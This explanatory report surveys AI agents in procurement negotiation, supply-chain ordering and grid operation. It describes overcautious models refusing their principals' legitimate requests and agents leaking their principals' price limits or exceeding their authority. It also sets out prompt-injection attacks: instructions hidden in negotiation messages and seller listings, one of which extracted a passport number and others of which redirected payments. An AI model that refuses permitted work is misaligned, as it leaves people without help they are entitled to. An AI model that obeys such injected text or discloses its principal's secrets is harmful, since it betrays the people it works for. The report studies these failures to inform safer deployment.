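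In the most striking case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and an Opus agent sold it for $65, with the same owner and the same buyer. That $27 gap is ten times the average, so it's a poor guide to what a company should expect. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, opened by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. Everyone in the market had the same $100, so this may not have revealed much, but revealing a budget would be expensive in procurement.

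People did not notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. So a company can't judge its purchasing agent by asking staff whether they are happy with it. It would have to run two agents on comparable deals.

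Giving the agent tougher instructions didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it did not pay significantly less. This was a friendly market among self-selected colleagues, with Anthropic's models on both sides, so the direction of the price effect is more trustworthy than its size.

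*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation, also found that weak agents got worse deals than strong ones. Nine models bargained over cars, electronics and houses, with instructions to stay within budget and not to reveal it unless necessary. A weak buyer facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and a weak seller facing a strong buyer took in 7% to 14% less. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and OpenAI's o3 in 2.7%. Some buyers named a generous budget as soon as the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that number, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted.

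These failure rates are out of date, since the better models of mid-2025, including o3 and GPT-4.1, already avoided paying above retail. But Zhu and colleagues found that agents bargained less hard when they had more money. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts across budgets was nearly nine percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. The rest seems to come from a tendency to accept the first affordable price, which newer models seem to share.

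### Deals that close at a poor price

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1 as buyers of a single product. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash. Microsoft scored each deal by the buyer's share of the surplus, as in the formula above. The models closed nearly every deal, but their shares clustered around zero, which in the hinge negotiation would mean paying about $4.40.

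Microsoft also compared each step the agents took with what a competent buyer would do, such as checking the available information and making counteroffers before conceding. GPT-4.1 did badly on that measure in 95% of tasks. The three newer models mostly took reasonable steps but still ended up with less than half the surplus in roughly 90% of tasks, so lack of effort doesn't explain their poor results. Telling the agents to push for the best possible outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its average share of the surplus by 0.12, which is worth less than four cents on the hinges.

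The agent may have treated the buyer's limit as its target. The seller always opened above that limit, so the agent first had to bring the price down to something it was allowed to accept, and it may have stopped there. If so, a company could give its agent a stricter limit than the real one, though it would lose some deals. It would also be sensible to check whether the newest models still do this, since all four models in Microsoft's test have successors.

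FeedBagel's *TERMS-Bench* summarises a test of 13 agents that had a compatible result. The leading models closed almost every deal but differed significantly in how much surplus they won. The percentage of negotiations that end in agreement, which vendors like to advertise, is therefore a weak measure of how well an agent negotiates.

Agents can lose money before negotiation starts by not shopping around. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation, customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, and the businesses' agents sent them proposals. Every model chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o reaching 100% in some conditions. A supplier facing agents like these would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its price. Raising the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the value customers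 got by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

A buying company can fix part of this without a better model. The program that runs the agent can hold all bids until a deadline and then show them together, as in a sealed tender, so that no bid reaches the agent first. The simulation did not test this, and an agent might still favour whichever bid it reads first, so the company would have to shuffle the order and test whether that works.

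### Loyalty, authority and confidentiality

An agent's duties to its principal go beyond price. American law holds human agents to duties of loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns these into checks that a program can run on the record of a negotiation. The first three duties count towards the main score. The last column below gives the range across models, from the model with the fewest breaches to the one with the most.

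| Duty | Example of a breach by the hinge agent | Share of negotiations with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty: never accept terms worse than the limit | Agreeing to $4.45 | 1–26% |
| Authority: get approval where the principal requires it | Accepting $4.35 when a buyer must approve anything above $4.30 | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality: keep the limit secret | Writing that the company can pay up to $4.40 | 2–80% |
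| Confidentiality: keep weaknesses secret | Mentioning that the factory runs out of hinges on Friday | 0–13% |
| Confidentiality: keep sensitive facts secret | Quoting another supplier's contract price | 3–33% |

The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, made from 252 situations such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each situation comes in seven versions. In one, the counterparty is cooperative. In each of the other six, it uses a different tactic: making lowball offers, stonewalling, trying to extract information, inventing a deadline, inventing a rule or hiding an instruction in its message. Sometimes the simulated principal tightens the limit halfway through. In a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

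Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. An agent had a *faithful success* if it reached the right outcome without breaching any of the three main duties. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, did this 75% of the time, and the worst did it 6% of the time. A simple rule-based program scored 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach, but a count of closed deals would have included them as successes.

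Models stated the limit far more often than they broke it. In one negotiation with the best-scoring model, an internet provider had offered a customer $140 in credit. The agent asked for $165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the provider agreed to at least $145. That figure was the customer's limit, which the agent had disclosed in what looked like firm bargaining, and the provider settled at exactly that amount.

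Liu also measured how much surplus an agent loses when its limit is disclosed. The rule-based program normally won 0.70 of the surplus available to a faithful agent. When Liu added one sentence stating the program's limit and changed nothing else, this fell to 0.00. The experiment's design partly explains the zero, because Liu's scripted counterparty responds to a disclosed limit by offering exactly that amount and never changing its offer. Two language models lost about 0.3 each in the same experiment, counting only cases where they had not disclosed the limit themselves and made a deal whether or not the sentence was added.

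Liu deliberately made the counterparty harsh. AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so an agent that reveals its limit today may not lose anything by it. A professional salesperson would probably exploit it.

Of the counterparty's tactics, hidden instructions lowered faithful success the most, by 12 percentage points compared with the cooperative version. Stonewalling lowered it by 9 points and lowball offers by 7. False deadlines and invented rules, both common in human hard selling, made no measurable difference. Models obeyed hidden instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one. In one case, a fake compliance notice required AI agents to confirm the account holder's passport number, and Gemma-4-12B supplied it along with her home address.

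Liu tested no leading closed models. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and Liu switched off or reduced the step-by-step reasoning that many of the models can do. The best closed models resist injection much better than these rates suggest. It's less clear that they are better at keeping a limit secret, because an agent can reveal one without being attacked, just by trying to be reasonable.

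### Counterparties that cheat

Someone negotiating against an AI agent can try tricks that would be pointless against a person. This was already clear in March 2025 from an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents, which all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

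The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their positions. Whenever an opponent then made an offer worse than the position it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique taken from a former FBI negotiator. The agent's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations.

Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition, and the rankings counted those ratings, so it did not win overall. The agent with the best combined results prepared privately before each negotiation, had safeguards to keep its plans from opponents, and reached agreement 81% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that friendly agents closed more deals but got less from each one. A company that needs its hinge supplier next year might reasonably accept that tradeoff. GPT-4o-mini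 is weak by current standards, so the competition is better evidence of what bargainers will attempt than of how often those attempts would work now.

Sellers can also manipulate an agent before it contacts them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or injected commands in their descriptions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injected commands often redirected all payments to the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but it accepted the first proposal every time in some tests, so its resistance to manipulation did not ensure that it chose carefully between offers.

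Some tactics contain neither a command nor a believable lie. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues used a model and 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining ploys, many absurd. In one, inspired by an article on neural networks, a buyer of coffee beans claims that its wallet software has hit a mathematical ceiling and cannot pay more than $3 per bean, which is less than the $4 each bean is worth to the seller.

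GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of these negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 17.1%. Without the ploys, GPT-5 made no such deals in 1,000 rounds. Even at GPT-5's rate, the company would make about 12 deals at a loss in 2,500 negotiations if every counterparty used these ploys.

The weakness also appears outside simulations. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

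A fixed rule against selling below cost would have prevented all of these losses, even if the agent didn't recognise the trick, but it would not have protected the rest of the surplus. Liu tested a similar rule on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, using code to block agreements the principal hadn't authorised. The code stopped nearly all of these agreements but didn't stop the agent from disclosing limits, because it didn't check the agent's messages.

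### Loyal agents that refuse too much

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, which tests whether an agent can keep its principal's secrets and still be useful to her. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone.) In the paper's worked example, a woman selling a car for $15,000 tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The agent reveals it when the buyer asks for her lowest price. When he then offers $11,500, the agent replies that this works and that she seems pretty motivated. Because an agent could keep every secret by refusing to discuss anything, the test also includes ordinary requests from the principal, such as summarising her own notes, and an agent that refuses those fails too.

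The 13 models mostly fell into two groups. Nine of them, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and several Gemini models, failed in fewer than 20% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, nearly always by refusing something legitimate. A procurement agent failing this way might refuse to tell its own company what the supplier offered. On a fresh set of scenarios, the models in the better group still revealed a secret in 18% of conversations and the principal's limit in 9%. The counterparty was another AI model, and a skilled human might have got them to reveal more.

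Li and Shi then wrote rules for the agents. Under these rules, an agent must treat the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency and credentials are bargaining tactics, and must keep public offers strictly inside the private limit. The rules halved one model's failures, from 25% to 12%, but backfired on the models that already refused too much. GPT-5-mini's failures rose from 44% to 76%. When Liu gave the same rules to Qwen3.5-9B, the model breached fewer duties, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points.

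Li and Shi also tried several ways of training small models to avoid this trade-off. The first round of their best method reduced both leaks and needless refusals, though each improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Further rounds, other methods and more training data all failed to produce a model that rarely leaked and rarely refused needlessly. They argue that the limit is structural, which seems too strong a conclusion from experiments on models with 8 billion parameters, especially as their two AI judges often disagreed about those models' borderline answers.

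However, Anthropic ran into a related problem with much larger models. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by Li and Shi, the previous version's training had included business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently made the model less honest, so it dropped it. Opus 4.8 was more honest, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A furniture maker that upgraded its purchasing agent to Opus 4.8 from the previous version could have paid more for its hinges.

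## Agents that run supply chains

After the furniture maker agrees a price for hinges, it still has to decide how many to order each week, book a truck and find out whether the truck has arrived. Companies already use agents for many of the phone calls and emails this involves. Letting agents decide how much to order is riskier, because a mistaken order misleads the supplier about demand, and the supplier may then make a larger mistake in its own orders.

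### What agents do in freight and inventory

C.H. Robinson (2026) is an American freight broker, a company that matches businesses that have goods to move with carriers that have trucks. It manages 37 million shipments a year and uses agents for these jobs, among others:

| Job | What the agent does alone | What people do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price quotes | Gets a price from the company's pricing software and emails it to the customer | Set the pricing strategy beforehand and give feedback afterwards | 32 seconds |
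| Orders | Reads the customer's email and enters the order | Set up and maintain the system | 90 seconds |
| Appointments | Chooses a time and requests it | Set up the system for each location | 1 minute |
| Unconfirmed pickups | Phones the carrier, records the answer and works out what to do next | Deal with unusual answers | Not given |

No employee has to approve a quote before the customer gets it, so quoting is at about Level 2 on the autonomy scale. Separate software calculates the price, within a strategy that the staff set. A customer would therefore find it hard to talk the agent into a discount, although the agent could still misread the weight or destination and send a wrong price.

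In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that truckload shipments got to market 11% faster when agents handled the orders and appointments, and that on-time pickups were 7% better. It also reported 42% fewer unnecessary return trips after missed pickups. These are the company's own figures. The first two are correlations, and the agents may have handled simpler shipments that would have gone more smoothly anyway.

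The logistics company DHL (2025) uses phone and email agents from HappyRobot, a startup, to schedule appointments, check shipment status and coordinate urgent warehouse work. DHL says the agents handle these conversations autonomously, which leaves staff more time for exceptions. The agents' commitments are small. A wrong appointment usually leaves a truck waiting at a loading dock, which is inconvenient but costs little.

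FreightWaves' *Monitor and manage multiple calls with the CloneOps.ai voice agent* describes a voice agent that answers questions about loads and negotiates freight rates while an employee watches several calls on a screen. The software scores each call by how badly it is going and lists the worst first, and the employee can take over at any time. This is the vendor's account of what its product can do, and it doesn't show how much bargaining brokers have let the agent do alone.

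Inventory planning involves larger decisions, and people seem to have kept more control over them. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer with more than 10 million products in its own inventory. A planner might ask it for the computer department's November sales plan. The system looks up the department's usual procedure, splits the job into steps, writes database queries and analysis code, and revises the remaining steps after each result. Once the plan is in use, another agent compares it with actual sales and recommends corrections. Planners apparently make the final decisions, which would put the system at Level 0, though Qi and colleagues don't specify who must approve what.

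They report that weekly data work fell by about 40%, the proportion of plans within 5% of the target rose by 22%, and stock availability rose by 2–3%. They compare these results with earlier performance, not a control group. Five of the eight authors work at JD.com.

Their worked example also shows why a planner is useful. The agent recommends raising the holiday promotion budget by 150%, which it expects to increase sales by about 15%. It's hard to see where the 15% came from, because the one database query shown fetches sales, page views and customer numbers but not promotion spending. A planner might ask about this before buying stock, but an agent with permission to place orders could buy it without that check.

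### The bullwhip effect

The *bullwhip effect* is the tendency of orders to vary more than the demand behind them, with larger swings at each step away from the customer. It happens even when everyone orders sensibly.

Suppose a shop sells 100 hinges a week and deliveries take two weeks. The shop aims to have two weeks' expected sales on the shelf or on the way, and it forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks. One week, customers buy 150. The average rises to 110, so the target stock rises from 200 to 220. The shop orders 170 hinges, which is 150 to replace what it sold and 20 to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back to 200, and the shop orders only 80. One week with 50 extra sales has pushed orders to 70 above the usual 100 and later to 20 below it.

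In general, if L is the lead time and p is the number of past periods in the average, this rule gives

order = (1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p periods earlier

If sales in different periods are independent and equally variable, the variances of the two terms add up. The variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is then

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so orders have more than twice the variance of sales after one stage. Frank Chen, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues published this result in 2000 as a lower bound, because adjusting safety stock adds more variation. Averaging ten weeks instead of five would reduce the ratio to 1.48, but the shop would be slower to notice a real change in demand.

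The wholesaler sees only the shop's orders and may reasonably treat them as demand. If four companies in a row use this rule, the variance of the last one's orders is at least 2.12⁴ (about 20) times the variance of sales. If all four could forecast from the shop's actual sales, it would be about 9 times the variance of sales. Real companies add to the swings by ordering in batches, stocking up during discounts and asking for more than they need when they expect a shortage.

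### Agents in the Beer Game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can run a chain like this. It uses the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next one up. Unsold beer costs $0.50 per case per week, and an unfilled order costs $1.00. Orders take a week to reach the supplier, and shipments take two weeks to arrive. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Only the retailer sees this demand, and the players can't talk to each other.

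Long and colleagues gave each position to a language model. Every week, the model received its own stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and replied with a number. They then tested four things a company could change: the choice of model, a budget, data sharing and the wording of the instructions. The table gives average costs for the whole chain over 20 weeks, and how much each of the last three changed them.

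| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with no help | $7,093 | $2,142 | $2,080 | $728 |
| Fixed budget | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
| Current customer demand shared with all | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| More specific goal in the instructions | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |

The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, so a budget or clever instructions were unlikely to make them perform well.

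More data did not always help. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Information about stock often made the swings larger.

The new instructions told the agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs. In Long and colleagues' results, costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A company that reused instructions from an older model, where they had worked, could therefore make a newer one perform much worse.

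The best agents, which used Qwen with a budget and shared demand data, had costs of $652, 80% below the $3,207 average for eleven teams of Georgia Tech students. A few disastrous teams pulled that average up. Qwen's costs were 62% below the median team's $1,735 and only 6% below the best team's $695.50. Seven of the eleven teams beat GPT-5 mini's average without help. Earlier research found that experienced managers play the game about equally badly, so using students is less of a problem than it sounds.

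It's also unclear which Qwen model won. The main text says Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5 3B, an older and smaller model. Both are tiny by current standards, so it is surprising that one beat GPT-5 mini by so much. Somebody should repeat the experiment before a company uses it to choose a model.

### The same chain with different results

Average cost doesn't show how much costs vary between runs, which matters more to a company that runs its supply chain only once. Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping demand and instructions identical. The last column below gives the standard deviation of costs as a share of the average.

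| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a budget | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Human teams varied even more, from about $1,580 to $14,755 in games of that length, excluding one team that spent almost $80,000. But those were different people, and a company can find out which of its planners are good, whereas GPT-5 mini alone could produce either a good or a terrible result on the same task.

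Long and colleagues call the pattern behind this the *agent bullwhip*. In the ordinary bullwhip effect, orders vary from week to week within one game, while in the agent bullwhip, the order for a given week varies from run to run. This variation grows both up the chain and over time. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, but the factory's differed widely. The variation remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it.

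The growth follows from the same feedback as before. Long and colleagues analyse a simplified chain in which each company aims for a stock of θ times its forecast, and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of λ. Suppose each agent's target also varies at random, with variance σ². Even with a fixed pattern of customer demand, the variance of orders at the kth company is at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

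For illustration, if θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, then Γ is 2.6 and the variance at the fourth company is at least 56σ². So if each agent's target typically varies by one case, the factory's orders vary by at least seven cases.

To make the orders more stable, Long and colleagues asked the models for each decision many times and used the most common answer. Neither 10 nor 100 answers per decision helped noticeably. They attribute this to the models' poor grasp of inventory. An agent that fails to count beer already on its way will probably make the same mistake in most of its 100 answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always made the same mistake would produce identical runs. Some randomness must remain in the most common answers, and the supply chain amplifies it.

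A budget that limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand worked better. It stopped agents with empty shelves from placing enormous orders. However, the researchers knew total demand in advance, and a real company doesn't. A company could therefore set the budget too high to prevent many disasters, or so low that shelves stay empty when demand really does double.

Further training reduced average cost the most. Long and colleagues had Qwen play batches of simulated games with random demand. After each batch, they adjusted the model to favor decisions that had led to lower costs than the batch average. Average cost fell by 40%, and the trained model's most expensive run cost less than the untrained model's average run. The improvement is more convincing because the test used a demand pattern that was not part of the training.

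However, this worked only when one model learned from all four positions and then played each of them. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training at all. Long and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on access to costs across the whole chain. But their best version also scored each decision by the costs of the agent that made it, so learning from every position may have mattered more than sharing a common goal. The furniture maker and its hinge supplier are separate companies, so they would have to pool their experience or buy the same model from a vendor that had trained it in a realistic simulation.

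Long and colleagues also compare agents only with students and other agents, leaving out an important competitor, the ordering formulas that inventory software has used for decades. A formula like the shop's five-week average would place identical orders in all 30 runs. It would still produce the ordinary bullwhip effect, but not the kind caused by agents. A language model might be more useful for reading news of a port strike and adjusting the formula's lead time than for choosing how much to order.

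### False data and stolen loads

An attacker can exploit the bullwhip effect by getting one false number into the chain. Suppose the attacker places fake orders for 50 hinges with the shop in a week when real customers buy the usual 100. The shop's agent orders 170. If every company up the chain follows the same rule, the wholesaler orders 198, the distributor orders 237, and the factory schedules 292, nearly three times real demand. Five weeks later, the distributor orders nothing. The companies are left with hinges nobody wants, and the attacker may have spent nothing if the shop lets customers cancel.

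The fake order contains no command for the agent, so resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help. The agent responds as its owner would want if the order were real.

An attacker who can edit stock records could similarly list 1,000 hinges on an empty shelf, and the agent would stop ordering. Delivery reports are another target, especially where agents pass them to each other. Johnson (2025) reports that one of C.H. Robinson's agents captured 318,000 tracking updates in a month from one type of phone call. A second agent entered them into the company's platform, where they helped predict arrival times. If a thief answered such a call and claimed that the pickup had gone normally, the false answer could spread through the system, and the search for the goods might start days late.

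Criminals already impersonate carriers without using AI agents. *Freight fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes criminals who use phishing emails and stolen logins to intercept information about freight and pose as legitimate trucking companies. A compromised email account may be all they need. The broker believes it is dealing with a carrier it knows and gives the thief the pickup details, and the goods leave on the wrong truck. This can damage the real carrier's reputation, even though it did nothing wrong.

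These criminals deceive people and take over accounts. Their success shows that stealing a carrier's identity is profitable, but not that anyone has stolen freight by deceiving an AI agent. The fake hinge orders and the false pickup call are also hypothetical.

Agents could make this kind of fraud harder, because software can call a carrier's known number every time, while a busy dispatcher may skip the call. But an agent that accepts a familiar email address as proof of identity would let a thief try for many loads at once, at any hour. Human supervision designed for ordinary problems might not help much. CloneOps.ai's screen, for example, gives priority to calls that are going badly. A thief who doesn't intend to deliver the load has no reason to argue about the rate, so the call would probably go smoothly and get low priority.

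A cap on orders or spending wouldn't stop the theft either, because the thief needs only one normal booking at a normal price. A cap would help more against fake demand, where the damage comes from unusually large orders. But that attack is harder to spot if an unstable agent already makes the factory's orders jump regularly for no reason.

### Are fully autonomous supply chains close?

Long and colleagues begin by citing unnamed experts who suggest that a fully autonomous supply chain, in which AI makes all the inventory and logistics decisions, may be close. The best argument for this is how quickly agents are spreading. FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* put the number of agentic tools at that company at 30, and by March 2026 the company reported hundreds of agents. The two counts may define an agent differently, but the agents' work has clearly expanded. They had handled more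 than 3 million shipping tasks by December 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025), and have since taken on quotes for international freight. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reports that agents have cut the time for those quotes from days to minutes.

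Most of what these agents do is still communication and routine choices, while people set the strategy and handle problems. Loadsmart (2026) advertises agents that do freight work from end to end, but sells them with support from human freight operators. In October 2025, Johnson found that most logistics professionals did not yet feel they were working differently. Some of the products may not be agents at all. In an opinion column, *The AI your tech company is selling you isn’t AI*, Hill (2026) argues that many "AI dispatch" tools for trucking follow fixed rules, which limits how far they can learn or adapt. Though only an opinion, this is a good reason to ask a vendor what its software decides.

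More autonomy also might not save money. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) scored agents in a simulated Beer Game on how independently they worked. The score was only weakly related to costs. More autonomy helped companies near the factory but hurt those near the customer. This doesn't fit neatly with the agent bullwhip, in which orders are least reliable at the factory end. A company there might therefore have lower average costs but a higher risk of a very bad month.

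The strongest current models are far more capable than those Long and colleagues tested, and they may order more consistently. Running the same game again would be a fairly cheap way to find out. A company could reasonably let a well-tested agent reorder hinges within a budget today. A fully autonomous chain is much further off, because dozens of separate companies would have to let their agents act on each other's orders and delivery reports, and an agent can't determine from an order whether the demand behind it is real.

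## Agents in critical infrastructure

An agent that helps run a power grid, like one that reorders stock, acts on data it can't check directly. If the grid's sensors and meters give wrong readings, the agent could cut off a town's electricity or damage a transformer that takes months to replace. Perhaps for this reason, most of the AI that utilities are known to use gives advice and leaves people to control the equipment.

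### From the pump to the billing office

The operational technology that runs a physical process ranges from single sensors to whole control rooms. Engineers often sort it with the Purdue Model, which ranks a utility's systems by their distance from the physical process. The table applies the model to an imaginary water plant. The AI uses in the last column come from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine government agencies in seven countries published in December 2025. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

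| Level | In the water plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | A chlorine sensor and the pump that adds chlorine | Supplies data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | The controller that speeds up or slows down the pump | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or keep the process in a safe state |
| 2, local supervision | The screen where an operator watches chlorine levels and changes the target | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
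| 3, site-wide supervision | The system that records data from the whole plant | Models that predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Purchasing, billing and email | Language models and agents that improve business processes or analyse exported data |

Mistakes are generally harder to catch at the lower levels. If an agent in the purchasing department orders too much chlorine, someone can send it back. If a controller at Level 1 gets the dose wrong, the chlorine may be in the water before anyone notices.

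Utilities have used machine learning for many years, mostly at Levels 0 to 3. A typical model takes a fixed set of readings and returns a number or a category. It can be wrong, especially after the plant changes and no longer resembles the model's training data. But it doesn't take text as input, so nobody can hide instructions for it in an email, and engineers can restrict its output to a safe range.

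Some of these models do control equipment. Google announced in 2018 that machine learning was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. The local control system checked each instruction against limits the operators had set, and the operators could take over at any time.

An agent built on a language model has far more freedom because it can read work orders and manuals and choose its own steps. CISA and its partners place language models mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where the models can work on data the utility has copied out of its operational network.

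### AI that only advises

In the power industry, the best-documented uses are in planning. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* (Canary Media) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy use AI for parts of the process of connecting new projects to the grid. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, is working with MIT on machine learning for the same purpose. These uses belong at Levels 3 to 5 because the AI produces a forecast, a ranking or a study, and people decide what to do with it.

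Advice can still cause trouble. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to needless shutdowns, and they tell utilities to compare the number of false alarms with how often equipment really fails. Suppose a utility has 200 generators and 1% of them fail in a typical month. Its software detects 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators. The share of alarms that are real is

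sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

where r is the failure rate, s is the share of failures detected and f is the share of healthy generators flagged. This comes to about 15%. Maintenance staff would find nothing wrong about five times out of six, and they might reasonably stop hurrying.

One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Wilden reports that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit of utilities' AI use in New York cited the risk of "growing dependency".

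For water and telecoms, it's harder to say how much utilities use AI at each level, because the agencies' guidance lists uses without naming the companies that have adopted them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that researchers and companies have proposed or built for four fields, including power systems and communication networks. It finds similar gaps in all four: agents lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, there is no standard way to test whether they are trustworthy, and human oversight is inadequate. Success on a benchmark also often differs from what real operations require.

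### How a grid agent works

Researchers have gone much further in simulations. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, describe a system that fixes *violations*, which are breaches of a grid's operating limits. A line might be carrying too much power, the voltage might be too high or too low, or part of the network might have lost its connection. In one test, a fault cuts off 13 of the 69 junctions in a model network. Grid-Agent handles a case like this in five steps:

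1. A topology agent reads the network data and lists the violations.
2. A planning agent, which runs on a language model, proposes a set of actions. Its instructions tell it to try switches first, then batteries, and to reduce customers' supply last. It must reply with commands that software can carry out.
3. An executor applies the commands to a copy of the network in a power-flow solver, a program that calculates how electricity would flow.
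4. A validator checks whether the violations have gone and whether the plan has caused new ones. It either approves the plan or restores the copy and asks for another plan.
5. A summariser explains the solution in plain language and saves the case as training data.

For the 13 disconnected junctions, the language model acting as planner might propose closing a switch that links them to a neighbouring line. The solver then calculates the physical effects. If this would overload the neighbouring line, the planner could add a battery or cut some of the demand.

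Zhang and colleagues tested six models as the planner. Four, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, fixed every violation in every scenario, including one that began with 29. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed less than six seconds on average. The two smallest models succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases. The weaker one, GPT-4.1 nano, rarely reduced customers' supply, which may be why it failed in cases where nothing else would work. All six models are old now, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

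However, the test took place entirely in simulation, where Grid-Agent can do things a control room can't, such as choosing where to place a battery and having it work immediately. Zhang and colleagues also left a comparison with conventional optimisation software for later, so their results don't show that a utility would benefit from replacing its current software.

### Testing an action before it happens

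Grid-Agent's solver test serves as an *action check*, a fixed rule or calculation outside the AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action. A small example shows how such a check works on a grid. Suppose two power lines carry 100 megawatts (MW) to a town, and each can safely carry 60 MW. In the simplified physics that many checks use, each line's share of the power depends on its reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current:

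flow on line A = P × x_B / (x_A + x_B)

Here P is the total power and x_A and x_B are the two reactances. The lines are identical, so each carries 50 MW.

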